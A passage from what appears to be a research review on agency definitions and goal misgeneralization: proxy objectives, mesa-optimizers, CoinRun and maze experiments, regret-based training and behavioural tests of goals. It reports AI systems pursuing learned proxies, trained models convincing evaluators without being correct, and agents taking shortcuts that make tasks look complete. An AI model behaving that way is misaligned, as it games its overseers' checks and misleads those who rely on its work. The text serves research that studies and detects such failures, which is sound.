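Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system adapts depends on which changes an observer chooses to count. Every policy that responds to its inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but fixed if only a change in the rule mapping inputs to outputs counts, since it always does the same thing given the same input. They describe this choice as arbitrary and conclude that agency is always relative to such choices. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

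The choice need not be arbitrary if one has a particular question. The tank's owners want to know whether the heating will keep the core at 60 when the room cools, the stream speeds up or a meter fails. They can count a change in heating as adaptation and list the changes in conditions they care about. The first premise then becomes a claim about how the agent would act, given whatever it could detect, and a frozen agent can satisfy it. This repairs the argument, but the condition no longer requires the agent to revise its policy and is much closer to the disturbance test. As with that test, the answer holds only for the changes on the list.

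#### Leaving adaptation out

*Agents and Devices* (2018) does not test for adaptation, but compares descriptions of a system to find the simpler one. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot. Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so it could count their rock as an agent. It also does little to distinguish a proxy from the intended goal, because "keep the wall at 65" and "keep the core at 60" are equally short and fit the tank's training equally well. Numerical measures of goal-directedness face the same problem.

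### Applying the definitions to language models

Language models seem well suited to these tests because an investigator can describe a change to them in words. Ward and colleagues argue that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 adapts well enough to its prompts for the behavioural definition to apply approximately. They gave it a scenario, added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed.

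In one test, a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

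Their last test shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, because it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. But the added sentence also named the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until then, or that the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. If the first explanation is right, GPT-4 had not intended to teach the user to make explosives, though it may have if the second is right.

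The same doubt applies to the successful tests, though less strongly. A sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives the model new information, which can change its answer for other reasons. The comparison with "apple" shows that GPT-4 was not reacting to just any fruit, but the ambulance test has no such control. The tests are also single exchanges, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would respond the same way.

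*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a more general version of this problem. A causal model makes predictions only when combined with an account of which real actions carry out its interventions. Researchers in experimental sciences usually agree on which actions these are, but there is no such agreement for language models. For example, someone could use several training methods to try to make a model more honest, and it is unclear whether these all count as the same intervention. An investigator could also guarantee an outcome by stating it in the prompt, by arranging the environment so that it happens, or by retraining the model in a world where it always happens. Stating the outcome in the prompt tests what the model does when told, whereas retraining tests the training process.

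Even a clean result leaves more than one explanation, because investigators usually don't know a language model's goals or beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts this with research on animals, whose basic drives are fairly easy to guess. If a model ignores a guarantee, it may not care about the outcome or may not believe the guarantee. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) therefore advises caution with words such as "deception" unless an experiment has shown that the model privately represents the truth while stating something false.

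*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter standard: a system has agency only if the objective behind its behaviour is its own. The paper reports that none of its experiments could establish that an objective was the system's own, because one supplied from outside would explain the same behaviour. By this standard, the banana test provides no evidence about GPT-4's own aims, since the prompt gave it the goal. But an agent can control a variable even if someone else chose the goal, as a controller does when it keeps the core at the 60 its owners picked.

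*Instrumental Choices* (2026) avoids some of the trouble with prompts by putting most of the incentive into the environment. It gives language model agents a task in a workspace where policy documents describe the official procedure, while logs and notes reveal a tempting shortcut. Two versions of the task permit the shortcut, but it is useful in only one. This comes close to the question in *Discovering Agents*, because the action stays the same while its consequences change. If agents take the shortcut more often when it is useful, the difference is evidence that they take it for what it achieves. But when the shortcut would both complete the task and make it look complete, the difference doesn't identify which result they are after. Separating those aims would require a version in which the shortcut achieved only one of them.

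## Proxy objectives in trained agents

### Selection and control

Training and the trained agent push the world toward a result in different ways, which Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* calls selection and control. A selection process, such as a training algorithm, produces candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. Bad candidates do no harm because only the final choice counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile's targeting system, gets only one attempt. Each action changes what it can do next, and it has to rely on what its sensors detect along the way.

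For the tank, the training procedure is the selector. It produces the controller, a policy that runs without the score.

Natural selection similarly favors organisms roughly by how many descendants they leave, which no organism can perceive directly. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that early humans could not have inferred the existence of DNA from their senses. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, but pain makes that calculation unnecessary. People therefore pursue food, company and comfort, which used to go along with having descendants, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

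Demski admits that the distinction between selection and control is not sharp. He considers defining selection as optimization in which only the end result matters, but natural selection, which he regards as an obvious case of selection, doesn't fit well. He also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing the same system. Either way, what training selected for is a separate question from what the agent keeps steady.

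In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and training rewards the light. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will both press as often as they can, so they earn the same score despite their different goals. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but a procedure that selects agents by their output cannot use that fact to choose between them.

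### Side-effect and instrumental alignment

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. When training produces such a system, they call its internal objective the mesa-objective, or learned objective. If the learned objective is a proxy that correlates with the training objective during training but not everywhere, they call the agent proxy-aligned. They illustrate two special cases with cleaning robots.

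In side-effect alignment, pursuing the learned objective happens to raise the training objective. Suppose a robot's learned objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot does well in training. Given the chance, it will scatter the dust again so it can sweep more.

In instrumental alignment, an agent improves its performance on the training objective because doing so helps it achieve its own objective. For example, a robot trained to clean floors might learn the objective of maximizing the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest way to get dust is to vacuum the floor. If the robot later encounters a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil instead.

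Only an instrumentally aligned agent steers toward the training objective. In Ward and colleagues' terms, it intends achieving the objective as a means, while a side-effect-aligned agent does not intend it.

The vacuuming robot is an imperfect example, though. If training rewarded a clean floor, cleanliness was not the robot's means of collecting dust, since the robot collects no dust from a floor that someone else has cleaned. Vacuuming both cleans the floor and collects dust. Hubinger and colleagues have a more general category for such cases, in which the agent pursues some third thing to advance its own objective and thereby advances the training objective too.

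A clearer example would be a robot whose learned objective is time spent in its charging dock, which its owners unlock only when the floor is clean. If both robots can wipe as well as sweep, new situations would separate them:

| New situation | Learned objective: sweeping dusty floors | Learned objective: time in the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Someone spills juice | Ignores it | Wipes it up |
| Someone leaves a bag of dust open | Scatters the dust and sweeps it up | Leaves the bag alone |
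| Someone leaves the dock unlocked | Goes on sweeping | Goes to the dock and stays there |

The juice is a disturbance test for floor cleanliness, and the dock robot passes it. The robot does control cleanliness, but only while it needs a clean floor to get into the dock. A side-effect-aligned agent fails when pursuing its learned objective no longer achieves the training objective as a side effect, whereas an instrumentally aligned agent fails when it finds another way to achieve its learned objective. Testing for one of these failures reveals little about the other.

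Some agents could fail without any change in their surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that tries to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning up dirt destroys it. The robot cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. They call this suboptimality alignment, because the robot's good behaviour depends on its mistake.

### Agents that do not search

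These categories apply only to agents that search over options, which none of the tank controllers does. Hubinger and colleagues adopted this restriction to exclude things like bottle caps. A bottle cap doesn't search for anything. It keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would.

Demski objects that the restriction also excludes much more powerful systems. A plant achieves complex results in a complex environment with no apparent internal representation of a target. A guided missile may track its target in a simple world model and calculate its steering from a formula, without comparing plans. Such a system could still do serious damage if training had directed it at the wrong target.

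One reason to concentrate on search is that an agent that searches will still look for whatever scores well on its own objective when given a strange input, whereas a controller without search may stop working. But Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming this link between search and coherent objectives, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

The categories carry over if "learned objective" is replaced by "controlled variable". The wall-holding controller is then side-effect-aligned, because holding the wall steady happens to keep the core at 60 degrees. In an instrumental case, a controller might hold the liquid in the tank's outlet pipe at 58 degrees by adjusting the reference value of an inner loop, which controls the core temperature using an estimate of it. This arrangement does no search, but it opposes disturbances to the core as a means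 of controlling the outlet temperature. If someone wraps a heater around the pipe, the outer loop will lower the core's reference value and the core will cool.

The outlet controller lets the core cool only if somebody else installs the pipe heater, but an agent that searched, and whose model included the heater, could turn the heater on itself. Testing such an agent means considering the situations it could create as well as those it might encounter.

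### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues something other than its training objective in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The coin example comes from the best-known of these, which used the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The levels varied in other ways, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a route.

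When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin was visible in the agent's input, which was the picture on the screen.

Counting coins would have been misleading, because an agent that runs through a level will bump into many of them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, slightly more than the 55.50% a baseline agent managed. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving right after passing it. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental contact by calculating how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see.

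When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere in the level.

The result with the moved coin ruled out the coin as the agent's goal, but the agent could still have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues separated these possibilities by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. However, the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values.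 One training run had therefore produced two networks with different proxies.

Location was a harder proxy to remove in mazes. An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so it is hard to call either choice a mistake unless the designers intended the agent to follow one of those features.

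In the keys-and-chests task, collecting keys was never a perfect proxy for the training objective. The agent moved through a maze collecting keys, each of which opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so a spare key was always useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

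Langosco and colleagues call key collecting an instrumental goal, because keys are a means to open chests. The term is easy to confuse with instrumental alignment, in which an agent pursues the intended goal as a means to its own goal. An agent that collects keys for their own sake, and opens chests when it comes across them, is side-effect-aligned.

### Defining the failure

In words, the definition that Langosco and colleagues give is that an agent placed in a new environment gets low reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". To make "appears to optimize" precise, they use the approach of *Agents and Devices*, which compares two kinds of description of a system. Let τ be the agent's trajectory, the record of what it did and what happened. Then

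p_agt(τ) = Σ over rewards R of p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ over devices d of p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

The upper formula gives the probability of the trajectory if the system is pursuing some goal. It averages the trajectory's probability over all candidate rewards the system might be pursuing, weighting each reward by η_agt, its probability before the system is observed. The lower formula does the same for devices, which are fixed rules that pursue no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

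The researchers calculated both quantities in a small grid, where each candidate goal was to reach a particular square. Lower values of −log p mean higher probability:

| Behaviour in the new situation | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after starting from a new square | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
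| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formulas distinguish competent behaviour from being stuck, as intended, but they give the right goal and the wrong goal the same score, 0.9999. The low reward distinguishes the two, but the definition sets no threshold for "low".

The definition is also only partly formal because someone has to choose the candidate rewards and their prior probabilities. Different choices can lead to different conclusions, and no choice of prior removes all the limits on inferring goals from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, that the calculation soon becomes intractable outside small environments, and that systems of several agents don't fit the division into agents and devices. They did not apply the formulas to CoinRun, where the evidence for a "move right" goal comes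 from tests like the permeable wall.

The definition also describes an event rather than a lasting property of an agent. The wall-holding controller controls a proxy even in the training room, but it is not misgeneralizing there, because the core is at 60. The definition applies only once a situation that separates the proxy from the intended goal has made the reward fall.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous if a different goal fits the training objective there. The paper proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that competently pursues the other goal elsewhere. The proof does not show how often this happens.

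It matters whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or lacks competence, because the remedies can conflict. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model could make matters worse, because the agent will plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

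### Training in separating situations

The obvious remedy is to include training situations in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how many of these situations are needed and whether a training method could find them without anyone knowing the proxy in advance.

Standard training draws levels at random from a fixed mixture and maximizes the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one level in 200 places the cheese away from the corner. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average is at most 0.005 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce that policy. In general, a policy that pursues the proxy goal can pass as approximately optimal whenever the share of levels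 that separate the two goals is no greater than the allowed shortfall from the best average.

Their alternative, minimax regret training, uses regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An adversary chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret, and training tries to minimize that worst case. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can fill training with levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the other 199 levels no longer dilute the loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within some margin of the best by this standard is within the same margin of the best score on every mixture of the available levels.

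Real adversaries only approximate this. The researchers tested two in small grid worlds. One stored and replayed levels on which the agent had shown high regret. The other also edited those levels to make similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. The share of separating levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with comparison runs at zero and 100%.

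When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents from standard training pursued the proxy, going to the corner, until about 10% of levels separated the cheese from the corner. All the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. In a second task, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy was going to the dish. Standard training produced agents that went for the cheese from about 1%, and regret-based methods again worked at lower shares. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

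Keys and chests was the hardest task. Standard training again needed about 10% separating levels, and the editing adversary did worse than standard training when it had to estimate regret from experience. It estimated regret by subtracting the agent's recent average score on a level from the agent's highest score on that level. On levels with 10 keys and only 3 chests, the agent seldom did well even by chance, so the estimate understated how much better it could have done. When the researchers gave the same adversary the exact best score for each level, it prevented misgeneralization in all three tasks, even with one separating level in 100,000. With no separating levels, the adversary had nothing to amplify, but further experiments showed that it could still succeed if its edits could create them.

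Exact best scores are seldom available outside small grids, so that result is more a demonstration of what better regret estimates could achieve than a method ready for use. Trainers must also be able to produce situations that separate the proxy from the intended goal, and the reward must be correct in those situations, both of which are demanding requirements. For the tank, that would mean running the controller in a cold room with an accurate thermometer in the core.

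Training also cannot supply information that the inputs lack. In the simplified tank, a controller without a flow meter cannot tell when the stream speeds up, so no amount of practice with fast streams would teach it to compensate each time. For agents that observe only part of their situation, the guarantee has to allow for the regret that no single policy could avoid.

### Predicting which proxy an agent will learn

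If training cannot include every situation that distinguishes the training objective from its proxies, it would help to know which proxy the training favours. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features than the training objective does, or that give more frequent feedback. Collecting keys is a proxy that gives more frequent feedback, since the agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests.

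In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

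The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had not required this. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to fit a score for each object, separately for each agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with the yellow gem, so neither result supports a general rule about what such agents attend to.

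Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises those values only until the goal object is worth a fixed amount. In a simplified version, suppose that the fixed amount is 4, that all features start at 0, and that colour and shape are equally easy to learn. Training on a red ring gives 2 to red and 2 to ring. A red cross is then already worth 2 because it is red, so further training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to cross. The agent now values red at 3, ring at 2 and cross at 1. It will usually choose a blue ring over a blue cross, even though its latest goal was a cross.

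The full model has ten such values for each agent, whose network has 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation. The study covers one kind of network, one training algorithm and simple mazes, with one run for each course of training.

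Brown and Young chose this problem because developers also train language models in several stages, but their experiments do not include language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the coin example. It distinguishes misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the goal given to the system is an imperfect proxy. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The evaluators' approval was the training objective in that experiment, so a system that pursued approval had not misgeneralized.

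Both problems may occur together in language-model agents that carry out long tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone notices. One proposed remedy is to have a separate model score each step of the agent's reasoning instead of only its final answer. According to the survey, the evidence for step-by-step scoring comes mainly from mathematics, where each step can be checked, and does not show that it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

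## What behaviour can and cannot show

Someone who receives a finished agent usually cannot retrain it, and may not know which situations its training included. They can still put the agent in situations they choose and watch what it does.

### Testing a trained agent

The disturbance test checks one suspected variable at a time. With a trained agent, it is quicker to start from a list, because the training usually suggests several quantities that the agent might be pursuing. The investigator looks for situations in which pursuing different quantities would require different actions, writes down the action expected for each, and only then runs the agent.

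Suppose that training always placed a lit red cross at the right-hand end of a T-shaped corridor, and the agent always goes there. It might be heading for red things, for crosses, for lit things, or just for the right-hand arm. Two situations are enough to separate these four rivals:

| Rival | Unlit red ring on the right, lit blue cross on the left | Unlit blue cross on the right, lit red ring on the left |
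|---|---|---|
| Right-hand arm | Right | Right |
| Red things | Right | Left |
| Crosses | Left | Right |
| Lit things | Left | Left |

Each rival explanation predicts a different pair of choices. If each test has two possible outcomes, n tests can produce 2ⁿ different records, and we can tell the rivals apart only if each predicts a different record. Distinguishing k rivals therefore takes at least log₂ k tests, which is two for four rivals and three for eight. The number is often higher. If each available situation separates only one rival from the rest, eight rivals can take seven tests, and if the agent sometimes makes mistakes, we need to run each test several times.

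Researchers have to state their predictions before the test because afterwards they can make almost any result fit whichever hypothesis they favour. If the agent ignores the cross, someone who expected it to seek crosses can always say that the lighting distracted it.

Behavioural tests compare only the explanations that the investigator has listed. An agent that follows the wall on its right would turn right both times, and an investigator who hadn't considered wall-following would wrongly conclude that it wanted the right-hand arm. Mixed preferences are also easy to miss. Suppose the agent adds up the values of an object's features, as in Brown and Young's model, with red worth 4, lit worth 2 and a cross worth 1. It would go right in the first situation, by 4 to 3, and left in the second, by 6 to 1. An agent that seeks only red things would make the same choices, so the investigator couldn't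 tell from them that this agent will go for lit things when nothing red is in sight.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran separating tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that had to move through a text map of a grid to a goal square. To check whether the agent depended on a particular layout, they reflected and rotated the maps and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. When they added a key that opened a door blocking the way, the agent fetched it and reached the goal in every run. When they kept the key but removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward it.

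In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If it had been indifferent to keys, it should have taken each route about half the time, unless something else made one more attractive. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in a copy of the grid without the key, but that difference could easily be chance. The agent mostly pursued the goal but was sometimes drawn to keys, so neither "it wants the goal" nor "it wants the key" fits these results well. An investigator could easily fail to consider this mixed explanation.

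### What an ideal experimenter could learn

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much of the reward an observer could identify by choosing the environments in which the agent acts. Some uncertainty remains whichever environments the observer chooses. An agent that values every state of the world equally may do anything at all, so no behaviour can rule out that an agent has no preferences. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, also does not change the agent's behaviour, and Amin and Singh treat such rewards as the same goal.

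Experiments can remove a different ambiguity, in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in the environments seen so far. In one maze, the agent always takes a shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like y and pass through it when that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, y has some value for it, and the distances indicate how much.

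Their main result assumes an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. The method has two stages:

1. Pair off the states. In each pair, the agent can stay where it is or switch to the other state, so its choice shows which it prefers. Keeping the winners and pairing them off again leads to the best state, and the same procedure with the losers leads to the worst.
2. In each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α by repeated halving until the agent is nearly indifferent. The value of α then gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

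With 1,000 states, 27 experiments are enough: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and seven halvings to fix every other reward to within a hundredth of the scale. So few are needed because the observer sees what the agent would do in every state, which means a single experiment gives information about hundreds of states at once. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

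The premises are demanding. The agent must behave optimally in every environment, which means that it must understand how each one works. Its reward must depend only on the state and must never change. Amin and Singh themselves considered the unlimited experimenter unrealistic, so they also studied one who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent and five others were worth 1. With a single maze, the best method they tried still had a largest error on any square that averaged more than 5. They also proved that an experimenter who always picks the maze guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan. Arghal and colleagues doubt that the premises hold for agents built on language models. Their own agent was not optimal and made more mistakes as the grids grew.

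#### When the agent's model may be wrong

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) drop the premise that the agent understands each new environment. Their agent acts as if it had an internal causal model, and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer knows this utility and has seen the results of every decision in training. The agent's model also predicts those results correctly, which they call grounding. They ask what the agent will do after the environment changes.

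In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common kinds, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 helps both of these and one of the other three. Treatment 0 helps one of the two with good blood pressure and one of the other three. In training, treatment 1 therefore helps three-fifths of patients and treatment 0 helps two-fifths. Then everyone also takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three kinds respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good.

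The system's model might predict that all three patients would do well on treatment 0 and badly on treatment 1. Treatment 0 would then be predicted to help four-fifths of patients and treatment 1 two-fifths, a difference of 0.4 in favour of treatment 0. Or the model might predict the reverse, so that treatment 1 would help everyone and treatment 0 one-fifth, a difference of 0.8 in favour of treatment 1. Both models fit the training data perfectly, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

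Bellot and colleagues prove that when an observer knows what value a changed variable will take, the observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative beats it under every model that fits the data. Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range of models that fit. They also prove that an observer who knows only that a variable has changed in some way cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

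The limits so far assume that the observer knows what the agent is maximizing, which is in doubt when the agent may have learned a proxy. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that maximizes its own internal notion of health. If the observer knows nothing about how that notion relates to the real marker of health, the system's behaviour in training puts no limit on its choices elsewhere. Suppose instead the observer knows that when the marker indicates health, the internal notion agrees at least 90% of the time. Treatment 1 could then be at most 0.64 worse than treatment 0 (the earlier limit was 0.4), and treatment 0 could be at most 0.82 worse than treatment 1 (the earlier limit was 0.8).

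These results describe worst cases. Training may strongly favour some of the models that fit the behaviour, so an observer may often guess correctly, but the behaviour alone does not guarantee a correct guess. Amin and Singh recover an unknown goal from an agent that understands its world, and Bellot and colleagues mostly study agents with a known goal and an uncertain world model. An investigator of a trained agent usually knows neither the goal nor the world model. For example, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may not want it, or may be wrong about where the corridor leads.

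### Devaluing the outcome and giving it away

Psychologists face a similar problem when a rat presses a lever for food. The rat may press because it expects the food and wants it, which they call goal-directed action, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing, which they call a habit. The two look the same during training.

Outcome devaluation makes the food unattractive without letting the rat discover what pressing now leads to. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had learned to press a lever received 40 free rewards on each of three days. After each session, the researchers injected half the groups with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the others with harmless saline. A day after the last session, every rat had ten minutes with the lever but no rewards. Rewards are left out of this test because a rat that got a disgusting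 pellet after each press would soon press less even if it had been pressing out of habit. A goal-directed rat presses less from the start. The researchers later ran a session with rewards to check that the injections had put the rats off the food.

*Stimulus control of habits* reports the pattern of a habit. While no pellets came, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed the lever about as much as the controls (no significant difference, p above 0.4). Once pellets returned, they pressed clearly less than the controls (p below 0.001), which shows that they had the aversion earlier but it had not affected their pressing. The rats in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* showed the opposite pattern. After eating their fill of one of two foods, they pressed the lever for that food less during five unrewarded minutes (p below 0.001).

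Researchers can express such results as an index, which *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* defines as

(V − D) / (V + D)

where V is the number of presses for the food that the rat still values and D the number for the devalued one. Sixty presses against twenty gives 0.5, and equal numbers give 0.

The other test, contingency degradation, leaves the food attractive but makes the action pointless. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of how much an action matters:

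ΔP = P(outcome, given the action) − P(outcome, given no action)

An experimenter can lower ΔP, the probability of an outcome after an action minus its probability without the action, by also delivering the outcome when the subject has not acted. In experiments with rats, the amount of reward also depends on how often the rat presses. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, therefore gave 57 rats water with one probability for each second in which they pressed and another for each second in which they did not. This let him vary ΔP whatever the pressing rate. *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* used a similar method with people and a simulated vending machine. Tilting the machine left or right released one of two snacks with probability 0.2. One snack also dropped with probability 0.2 whenever the person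 had done nothing for a second, so ΔP was 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for that snack and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for the other. Someone who tilts the machine to get snacks should tilt it less for the first snack and keep tilting it for the second.

#### Running these tests on a trained agent

Researchers could devalue the coin for an agent like the one in CoinRun by placing the agent beside a coin and penalizing contact until it avoided the coin. Then they would stop all training and start the agent at the beginning of a full level. If it still ran toward the coin and swerved only at the last step, the coin's new value was not guiding its route. The extra training might also have disturbed the network in general, so they would need a comparison. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, exposed their rats to a second reward besides the one they pressed for. Researchers could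 similarly penalize another copy of the agent for touching an unrelated object and check that its route to the coin stayed the same.

An experimenter can devalue an outcome for a language model agent simply by changing its instructions, for example by telling it that nobody needs the report it has been compiling. This tests only whether the agent's actions follow its instructions about the outcome.

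A devaluation test detects agents that choose actions based on the outcome's current value. Many good controllers do not work that way, so an agent can fail the test and still control something. For example, the wall-holding controller counteracts every draught, but the only way to devalue a steady wall for it is to change its reference value.

To apply contingency degradation to the tank, an experimenter could add a second heater that holds the core at 60 whatever the controller does. The controller must be able to detect this, just as an agent must be able to detect the guaranteed outcomes in the test that Ward and colleagues proposed. Using the first heater must also carry some penalty, or even a controller that aimed at the core would have no reason to stop using it. Rats learn the new contingency during the experiment, but an agent whose training has ended can do so only if it keeps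 some record of what has happened during the run.

### Scores for goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to measure how strongly behaviour points to a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a policy by how well the assumption that it pursues a given utility predicts its choices. To avoid assuming that the agent is perfect, they consider every level of success it could have. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, since any less random policy would build in extra assumptions. Their measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

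MEG_U(π) = max over π̂ of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π̂(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, U is the utility, and π̂ ranges over those most-random policies. D ranges over the decisions, and n_D is the number of options in each. The first logarithm measures how well π̂ predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a uniform random guess would.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes toward it with probability 0.8. The best predictive policy also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, 0.19. The maximum for one choice between two options is 0.69, which a mouse gets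 if it always goes to the cheese or always flees from it, because both behaviours are equally predictable from the cheese's position.

The same calculation shows what happens with a proxy. Suppose a mouse always goes right and ignores the cheese:

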